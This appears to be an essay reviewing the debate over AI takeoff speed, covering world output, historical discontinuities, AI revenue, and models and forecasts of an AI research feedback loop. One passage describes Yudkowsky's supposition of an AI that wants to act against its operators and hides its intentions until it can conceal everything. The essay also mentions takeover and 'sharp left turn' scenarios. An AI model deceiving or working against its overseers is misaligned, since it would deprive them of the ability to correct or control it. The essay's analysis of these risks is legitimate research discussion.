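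World output is a doubtful measure of AI progress. The forum post *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using it as a proxy for takeoff speed, and *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes how output can fail to track AI progress. AI could improve gradually for years while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then dominate it soon after becoming large enough to notice.

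A reply to that second post, apparently by Christiano because the writer treats the test as his own, gives a simple model. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. People produce 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year. In the four years before AI catches up with people, its output rises from about 1 unit to 100. Total output rises from 101 to 200, which is a full doubling once slight growth in human output is included. The next year, AI output reaches 300 and total output reaches 400. Total output has doubled in four years and then again in one, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

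If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would come as AI output rose from 12.5 units to 125, taking the total from 112.5 to 225. Total output would have grown by only about an eighth in the four years before that, so the takeoff would count as fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, without a jump, so the test measures speed more than continuity. A fast result would not show that Christiano was wrong about weaker systems coming first.

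Real economies differ from the model in ways that may slow takeoff. People and AI together can produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone, so AI would start to raise total output earlier. The same reply gives perhaps a 30% chance that one such effect, which arises because AI handles short tasks better than long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

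Gradualists also appeal to the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) studied how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. The team deliberately looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose measures with usable data, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and calculated how fast each measure had been improving.

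The team measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. It counted jumps of more than ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value obviously departed from it.

The team examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and twelve had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

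| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
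| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
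| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends is 32%, but AI Impacts treats that as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that seemed likely to jump. Nuño Sempere, who tried to sample technologies without looking for jumps, got 24%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%, because the field is decades old, nobody has pointed to anything in its future like the new physics behind the atomic bomb, and a jump near human-level ability is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

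*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an average of about one large, robust jump per thousand years of each trend, or a 1% chance per decade. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. That share may be a better guide to takeoff than the rate per decade, because AI could make centuries' worth of ordinary progress in a few years. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

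The kinds of measures that jumped support Christiano's emphasis on competition. Sixteen of the trends tracked features that were not the main purpose of the product, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the others. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was a poor weapon. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for gradualists, because governments cared a great deal about explosives and the power of a pound of bomb still jumped from that of about two pounds of TNT to that of about 4,500. Even so, the team found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

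The speed of transatlantic travel jumped for a different reason. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes kept getting faster before they could cross the ocean, and when one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could have similar thresholds. A system may save little labour while a person must check its work line by line, then save a great deal once it is reliable enough to work unchecked.

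AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no argument strong enough to raise the probability of a discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate" for technology in general, but it treats the question as open. The direct evidence from AI was thin. Chess programs improved between 1984 and 2018 without a jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, didn't produce such a jump either, though the contest it won had only two years of earlier results. Different tasks would have given a different answer. Alexander accepts that DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold were discontinuous improvements on earlier programs for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.

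The ten-year threshold also suits bridges better than AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows more than 100,000-fold in ten years. A sudden jump of two years' progress, at the faster recent pace of one doubling every four months, would multiply it by 64, from 12 hours to about 19 working weeks. AI Impacts would not have counted such a jump, though it could matter a great deal for control. The historical record makes a sudden jump of a century's progress in AI unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a jump of a few years.

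### What gradualists expected

The most direct evidence comes from the period before superintelligence. If gradualists are right, AI should first attract huge investment and earn huge revenue, several companies should stay near the frontier, and AI should do parts of many jobs before it can do all of them. The classic sudden takeoff, in which a small project finds the key idea, could happen without any of these developments.

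Companies are now investing heavily in AI. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that these four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% that year, although not all of it is for AI. Revenue is growing even faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). In September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios) cited unnamed sources who put it at about $70 billion. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

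One gradualist proposed a way to turn revenue into a likelihood ratio. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff might think that general-purpose AI will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year when the takeoff begins, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps are ruled out, so this person would have given that outcome a probability of two-thirds. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff, with revenue in the tens of trillions, would have considered it almost certain. The evidence therefore favours gradual takeoff by about 3 to 2.

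OpenAI and Anthropic now earn a combined $135 billion or so a year, which is just over four of the six steps, and the same method gives a ratio of about 3 to 1. That ratio is only as reliable as the forecast assigned to people who expect a sudden takeoff, and most of them have not named a range. Someone who had always expected weak AI to become a $200 billion industry would have no reason to change their mind yet.

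The same figures make a fast result on Christiano's test more likely. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between 2024 and 2025 and has more than tripled again since, if Axios is right. In the model above, growth at that rate gives a fast result if it lasts until AI rivals human output. It would have to last a long time, however, because $135 billion is only about a tenth of 1% of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year.

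Several companies have also stayed close to the frontier. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 53 points on a combined index of ability, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Two weeks later Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, claimed 46.3 points for a model that anyone can download, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Hanson and Christiano would expect a small lead at the top of a public ranking.

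Public rankings cannot show how far ahead a company's private models are. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI had kept the model secret for months at most, whereas Hanson's scenario involves long secrecy. But if AI progress sped up, a few months would be a much larger lead in capability.

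Partial automation has come first as well. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, although the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. In software, the effects on output can lag because other parts of the work still take people's time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Gradualists predicted this uneven, incomplete usefulness, but they also predicted a transformed economy, which AI has not yet produced.

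### How far the evidence should move people

The leading gradualists have made modest claims for this evidence. In a later reply about his output test, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from one in three to 40–50%, even though he had come to think a true jump less likely, at below 10%. Almost all of the probability of a fast takeoff had moved to cases near the boundary, where growth is smooth but slightly too fast to pass the test.

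The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects a sudden takeoff, but a commenter on one of his 2025 essays judged that the massive investment in AI favoured the gradual view by about 2 to 1. The commenter called this real evidence but not a huge update. It would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 90% to 82%, or from one in three to one in five.

The same commenter put the chance that a small team with very little computing power would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks at about 3%. The commenter thought a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress was much more likely, at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% at any point before it far surpasses people. Investment and revenue are mostly evidence against the first scenario, because they make it hard for a small team to outdo the whole industry. They are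 weaker evidence against a jump inside one of the companies spending the money.

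## The case that smooth progress says little about sudden takeoff

People who still expect a sudden takeoff mostly accept that AI has improved smoothly so far, but they deny that this is much evidence about the next step. Yudkowsky set out this position on 14 September 2021, in a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* and a debate with Christiano that followed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript that November (MIRI 2021). In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so a chart of output would give no warning.

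### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one, but he doubts that its effects will be only slightly smaller. An AI built on 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may have much less than 95% of the full ability, and 95% of the ability may produce much less than 95% of the effect. For example, Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction. Similarly, no earlier cryptocurrency used most of Bitcoin's ideas to carry a tenth of its traffic.

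An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities grew evenly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what its actions mean. It holds off because the operators would catch it. A slightly better version that can hide everything no longer has that reason to wait.

His main evidence is the step from chimpanzees to humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humans' impact on the world. He is not persuaded by Christiano's objection that evolution was not selecting for skill at technology. Evolution selected early humans for chipping hand-axes and outwitting one another, and humans later used the same brains to build nuclear reactors. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argues, some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must bring many skills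 at once, and AI developers might find a similar change.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, named the AI version of this step the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expected that at some point an AI would start to master fields such as physics and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He also expected that whatever had kept the AI well behaved until then would not carry over to these new abilities.

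The human case shows that such a step is possible, but not that AI will take it. Yudkowsky himself allows that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, may follow a more gradual path than evolution did. It learns huge numbers of shallow patterns, which make a system useful in many areas before it can think deeply in any.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong offered a rival explanation of the human step. An animal's brain goes through billions of steps of learning for each step of evolution, but that learning is lost when the animal dies. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, learning overtook evolution. On this account, humans pulled ahead because they stopped losing what each generation had learned. AI developers can save and copy a trained model, so they have never lost knowledge to the same extent.

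Christiano responds to the general argument about thresholds by arguing that a weaker system would have crossed them first. If a prototype can improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier system could probably have done it in a month, and so would have taken off first. This argument is persuasive when the weaker system can do the same job more slowly, but less so when it cannot do the job at all, as with an AI that would certainly be caught.

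### A jump at a level not yet reached

Even a perfectly smooth record covers only systems below the capability level at which a jump is predicted. Another LessWrong commenter, who expects a fast takeoff, wrote that the smoothness so far had been "mildly surprising" but was not what most of the old debate was about. According to the commenter, people had expected fast, discontinuous progress once AI could do AI research and improve itself.

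"Mildly surprising" implies a likelihood ratio a little above one. Suppose a gradualist would have given a smooth record up to now a 95% chance, and someone who expects a jump later would have given it 80%. The record favours the gradualist's view by about 1.2 to 1, so a person who had put the probability of sudden takeoff at one in three would lower it to about 30%.

Byrnes has made the same objection to deriving a likelihood ratio from AI revenue. He said his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of today's AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He would forecast that revenue from other things he knows, such as the size of the markets.

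Christiano disagreed, arguing that anyone who expects a sudden takeoff also expects that weaker AI will not have transformed the world first, so they must expect its usefulness to stop growing at some level. If they can't say why that level should be $1 trillion in revenue rather than $100 billion, each tenfold rise should make them somewhat less confident. He added that small amounts of evidence add up. Ten independent observations that each favoured gradual takeoff by two to one would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 99.9% to about 50%.

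Christiano is right that evidence from before takeoff could count against the sudden-takeoff view. But smooth progress so far counts against it only to the extent that its proponents expected something different by now, and many of them did not.

The threshold may also be less sharp than the argument requires. Someone replying to the LessWrong commenter guessed that AI was already doing closer to 20% of his own work than 1%, and could not see why everything should change between 99.99% and 100%. If AI takes over research gradually, any effect on the pace of progress should also appear gradually.

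### A different kind of algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives a more radical reason to set the trend aside. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, but a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain, will. If he is right, the scaling curves don't describe the kind of AI that would become superintelligent.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which contains about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. People with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which is obviously connected to life on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful algorithm must still be undiscovered.

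Byrnes guesses that training an AI of this kind to human level would take about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card. Once the method first looks relevant, reaching superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models reach superintelligence, puts the figure in the millions. Byrnes expects the same progress to take at most two calendar years, and he does not rule out that it could happen in a single training run. He thinks all this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

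There would be little warning because the new method would be useless for most of its development. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it taught itself board games. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The new AI would attract little money or attention until it could do something language models could not, and by then most of the hard work would be done.

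This account does not depend on AI improving itself. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* relied heavily on AI becoming much better than people at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would already have the general ability that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten a period that would be short anyway.

Byrnes argues that such a profitable algorithm could still be undiscovered, though he concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare when there is so much money to be made. His examples are wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented much earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. Suitcases are a weak comparison because nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one because a proof could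 be elegant and still take generations to find.

Other readers questioned the speed. One, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years of research to get this far. The same reader suggested that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Another reader pointed out that neuroscience is already an old field and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years.

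Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff would require a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think what that bottleneck would be. He attributes the long run of improvements in language models to their dependence on data and compute, which he argues a brain-like AI would not share.

Measurements of existing designs don't support Byrnes's view, but they don't refute it either. One commenter compared five language models with different designs and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity varied only about sixfold. Byrnes's scenario requires a thousandfold reduction in compute relative to the models of 2022. But the commenter suspected that the narrow range was mostly a selection effect. All five designs also learn by predicting text, the approach Byrnes expects to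 fail.

Another test of his theory is whether language models stall. He predicts, for example, that they will never write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. As of late 2026, they are well short of that and do badly on work that requires judgement, but they have also produced research mathematics that few people in 2021 expected from them. As they improve, there is less need to assume an undiscovered algorithm to explain how superintelligence could arrive.

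### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky also doubts that "progress was smooth" rules anything out. He wrote that whatever happened, people could look back over the earlier systems and decide that the final one was not unprecedented.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the point with the steam engine. Depending on what counts as an engine, its history begins with Thomas Newcomen's pumps in the coal mines, with the nearly useless devices of Denis Papin and Thomas Savery, or with contraptions from antiquity. Each choice gives a different curve, and a historian who can pick the measure and the starting date will always find a smooth one. Even an AI that rewrote itself into a superintelligence over a weekend would pass through a chain of versions, each a modest improvement on the last, and someone could plot those versions as a smooth curve.

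This is a good objection to curves that people choose after the fact, but it has much less force against forecasts. Epoch fixed its index and trend line before it saw GPT-6 Astra's score, and the trend line's prediction was off by less than a point. METR published its time-horizon trend in 2025, and later models have matched or exceeded it. If a new model had arrived with ten times the predicted horizon, nobody could have hidden the jump by switching to another measure.

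Yudkowsky's more basic doubt is whether these measures capture what matters. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano suggested tracking how much compute a fixed task requires, or how much value a fixed investment produces. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a "cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of real AI progress would be. If that question has no answer, a smooth curve proves little about real progress, but nobody can claim that real progress has been jagged either.

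People can also pick out examples of jumps. In 2026, they could cite the leap in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Yudkowsky did something like this in November 2021, when he suggested that a program called EfficientZero might falsify Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time. By one outside estimate, EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from about a quarter of the experience the previous program would have needed. Christiano guessed that the field had already improved twofold and fourfold in the two years before, and noted that few people were working on the problem.

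Yudkowsky replied that the system that ends the world might also come from a field where few people were working. Christiano responded with a firm prediction that any method leading to transformative AI would have more work behind it than language models had in 2021. A major application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. The gradualist claim is therefore falsifiable, and the leading systems of 2026 come from the most heavily funded line of AI research.

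### What each side predicted

Christiano complained in MIRI's transcript that Yudkowsky kept describing gradualists as surprised by events but would not say what he expected next. They tried to agree on a bet about Codex, the programming model that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano suggested that its income would start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. Yudkowsky did not think he would be entitled to much surprise if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He explained that his confident claims were about a later stage, when AI was well beyond human level.

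Some forecasts did emerge from their exchanges.

| Forecast | Who made it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output will double over four years before it doubles in one | Christiano, 2018 | No sign of the four-year doubling |
| Coding assistants will improve step by step and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe | Christiano, 2021 | Right so far |
| Nvidia will lose its large markup on AI chips | Christiano, 2021 | Wrong so far |
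| AI will not attract trillions of dollars of investment and revenue before the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Investment is heading that way, but revenue is far lower |
| An AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, Christiano about 8% | It happened in July 2025 |

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either Yudkowsky or Christiano. The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, and on one estimate the boom in investment favours the gradualists by the same ratio. But the Olympiad result is evidence that AI progress in mathematics was faster than Christiano expected, which can happen without a sudden jump. Nvidia is relevant because Christiano expects competition to wear down large leads. When Yudkowsky asked how a chipmaker could sustain a tenfold markup in a field with so much money at stake, Christiano guessed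 that it couldn't.

Yudkowsky's predictions were most vulnerable on investment. Christiano described an industry with trillions of dollars behind it, and Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model because he expected regulation to stop AI from earning that much. But when Christiano asked what the world might look like in ten years without human-level AI, Yudkowsky's list included much better coding tools and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry, so AI revenue at today's level does not contradict him.

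In 2008, Yudkowsky named an AI that rewrites its own algorithms as the biggest break with the past, and those who share his view still expect the jump at that point. Gradualists often suspect that the threshold for sudden takeoff keeps moving as systems improve, but that suspicion is unfair to this version of the argument, which is about self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's wider picture of takeoff has changed more. By 2017 he preferred to talk about "capability gain" in general, with self-improvement as only one part of it. A commenter who agreed with much of his case recalled that MIRI used to stress a takeoff that would come before narrow AI had changed the world much, and criticized him for not admitting that his view had changed.

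The suspicion is most justified when the threshold is general intelligence. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", less deep than a chimpanzee's. Christiano later asked people who distinguish shallow from deep generality for a list of tasks that language models could not do, and said he had seen only vague discussion. Without such a list, they can call each new ability shallow after it appears, which is the same fault Yudkowsky finds in smooth curves.

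### The bet on economic growth

The LessWrong commenter who called the smoothness mildly surprising still offered to take a two-to-one bet that Christiano's central forecasts would turn out false, including the one about world output. The commenter thought AI was gaining ability much faster than it was producing economic value, and that automated research would widen the gap. The commenter would even have been somewhat surprised to see the world economy double at all before growth became far faster.

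That now looks like a reasonable bet. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy grows at about 3%. If an AI takeover came in three years, as Christiano fears it may, world output could complete a four-year doubling before then only if it grew by about 25% a year from now on.

Another commenter compared the two forecasts in a way more generous to Christiano, who seemed to have expected AI to earn more than $10 trillion a year before it could easily take over the world. The commenter thought that unlikely, but thought revenue would probably have passed $1 trillion by that point, which on a logarithmic scale would be closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's.

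In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before an AI catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. Any bet of this kind would be awkward to collect because, as Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could not win until the catastrophe had happened.

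## The case that a smooth curve can still become very fast

An intelligence explosion could happen without a jump, because AI could speed up AI research gradually. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research group Forethought think one will probably happen once AI can do all AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, now expects it to begin in 2027, and Christiano sees a serious chance of that.

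Other technologies have improved quickly without sudden jumps. The essay *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator. In 2014 they made crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 their faces could nearly pass for photographs. Each paper used more computing power and improved a little on the one before, but the papers came quickly.

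The essay also argues that a feedback loop need not break a trend. Economies contain feedback loops, since wealth pays for investment that creates more wealth, yet they often grow along smooth exponential curves.

### The research feedback loop

The simplest model of the loop follows software efficiency, which is roughly how much useful AI work developers can get from a fixed amount of hardware. Suppose that each time the total research effort to date on AI software doubles, efficiency doubles r times, where r is called the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

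To double efficiency once, researchers must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But if AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do each month on the same hardware. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

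If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts 6 months. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the first three take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months. The table shows how many months after AI takes over the research each doubling ends.

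| Doublings completed | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 18 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 24 | 39.6 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 36 | 85.8 |

After two years, software would be about 190 times as efficient at r = 1.5, but less than 8 times as efficient at r = 0.7. At r = 1.5, an endless series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Until it does, the curve is continuous, as it is at r = 0.7.

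We cannot predict which curve progress will follow after automation from how smooth it was before. While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers, so progress depends on how fast companies add them. Efficiency doubles every 6 months if total effort doubles every 9 months and r is 1.5, but also if total effort doubles every 4.2 months and r is 0.7. Both histories are the same straight line on a logarithmic chart, so estimating r requires knowing how fast research effort grew as well as how fast software improved.

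The model simplifies by assuming that AI does all the research without waiting for people, that the amount of hardware stays fixed, that r never changes, and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more general factor, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to share a limited supply of computers. The threshold is still r = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. The middle values they chose imply a p of 0.3. With that p, an r of 1.5 and a first doubling of 6 months, the infinite series of doublings would take about seven and a half years instead of 29 months.

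Davidson and Houlden also let r fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. They estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations while learning over a lifetime. They assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10^28, which would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient. Even human learning could be more efficient, because an expert spends only a small part of life studying the relevant subject. They conclude that efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16, but admit that much of this is guesswork.

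### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
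| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware would no longer open up easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Improvements will become harder to find | 1.2 |

The final estimate of r is just above the threshold of 1, but it is very uncertain. It allows for values from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 60% of the probability is above 1. The first adjustment doubled the estimate, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down after automation.

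Davidson and Houlden's forecast also depends heavily on how much research speeds up when AI first takes over. They imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Progress would speed up by much less than that, because all those systems would share the same computers. In their model, the larger number of researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied speedups between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious middle value of 8, within a range from 2 to 32.

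They estimate a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They attribute only about half of recent progress to better software, so without new hardware, three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress. At eight times the recent pace, that would take nine months even if r were exactly 1 and the pace stayed constant. The three-year forecast therefore depends more on a large initial speedup than on later acceleration, while ten years of progress in one would usually require both.

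OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after GPT-3.5, and Davidson and Houlden expect the next such stretch to begin with systems that already match human researchers. They have little confidence in their exact numbers. They also assumed that progress would follow smooth trends, so their results are not evidence against a jump.

### Whether experiments limit the loop

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the feedback loop adds researchers but not computers. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with few computers might choose experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and make fewer mistakes, but at some point the only way to find out whether an idea works may be to try it at full scale.

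The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1, so extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If labour and computing power matter equally, 900 times as much labour with the same computing power has the same effect as 30 times as much of both. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would have slightly less effect than doubling both, and no amount of extra labour could exceed that limit, so the research loop would stall however many AI researchers a company ran.

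In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress only 40% more slowly, which suggests that thinking can replace a good deal of computing power. But under full automation, each unit of labour would have about a nine-hundredth of the computing power it has now, which is far outside anyone's experience. Davidson and Houlden give another reason to doubt that experiments tightly limit progress. Software has kept improving even though companies can run no more of the most useful experiments than before. Those experiments are about as large as the leading models, which have grown along with the computers.

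Others expect the loop to be much weaker. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden discuss, doubt that it could improve algorithms more than tenfold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology.

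Training data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. In other fields it may need human examples or real-world experience, unless someone finds a way for it to learn from much less data. A feedback loop confined to work that can be checked could still speed up the programming side of AI research, but it would be slower to produce an AI that surpassed people at everything.

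Change could still be fast if the software feedback loop is weak. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely, even without that loop and even if computing power stops growing.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project tries to estimate when the loop would begin in earnest. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use the world's best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

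The group's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's middle estimate for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

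They used several methods, which gave the dates below.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Includes further speedup from AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the growth in how much workers say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 | No |
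| Davidson's simple model, if the loop sustains itself | During 2027 | Yes |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

Three of these methods assume no further acceleration from the loop, and they still give dates in 2027 or 2028. Someone could therefore reject the r model and still accept most of the forecast by expecting the recent pace to last. It is much less certain that the pace will last. The essay *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who think Anthropic's gains come from its spending on computing power, which has grown even faster. Companies cannot keep multiplying that spending as easily as they can copy software.

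February 2027 is the least trustworthy date in the table. Before METR's report, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR now implied. The group kept only the rare runs that had predicted such a speedup. But a result so unlikely under the model may mean that the measurement or the model is wrong, and keeping the most extreme runs would fix neither. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error without reaching a firm conclusion. The forecast also moved later when they required the runs to match a lower estimate for May.

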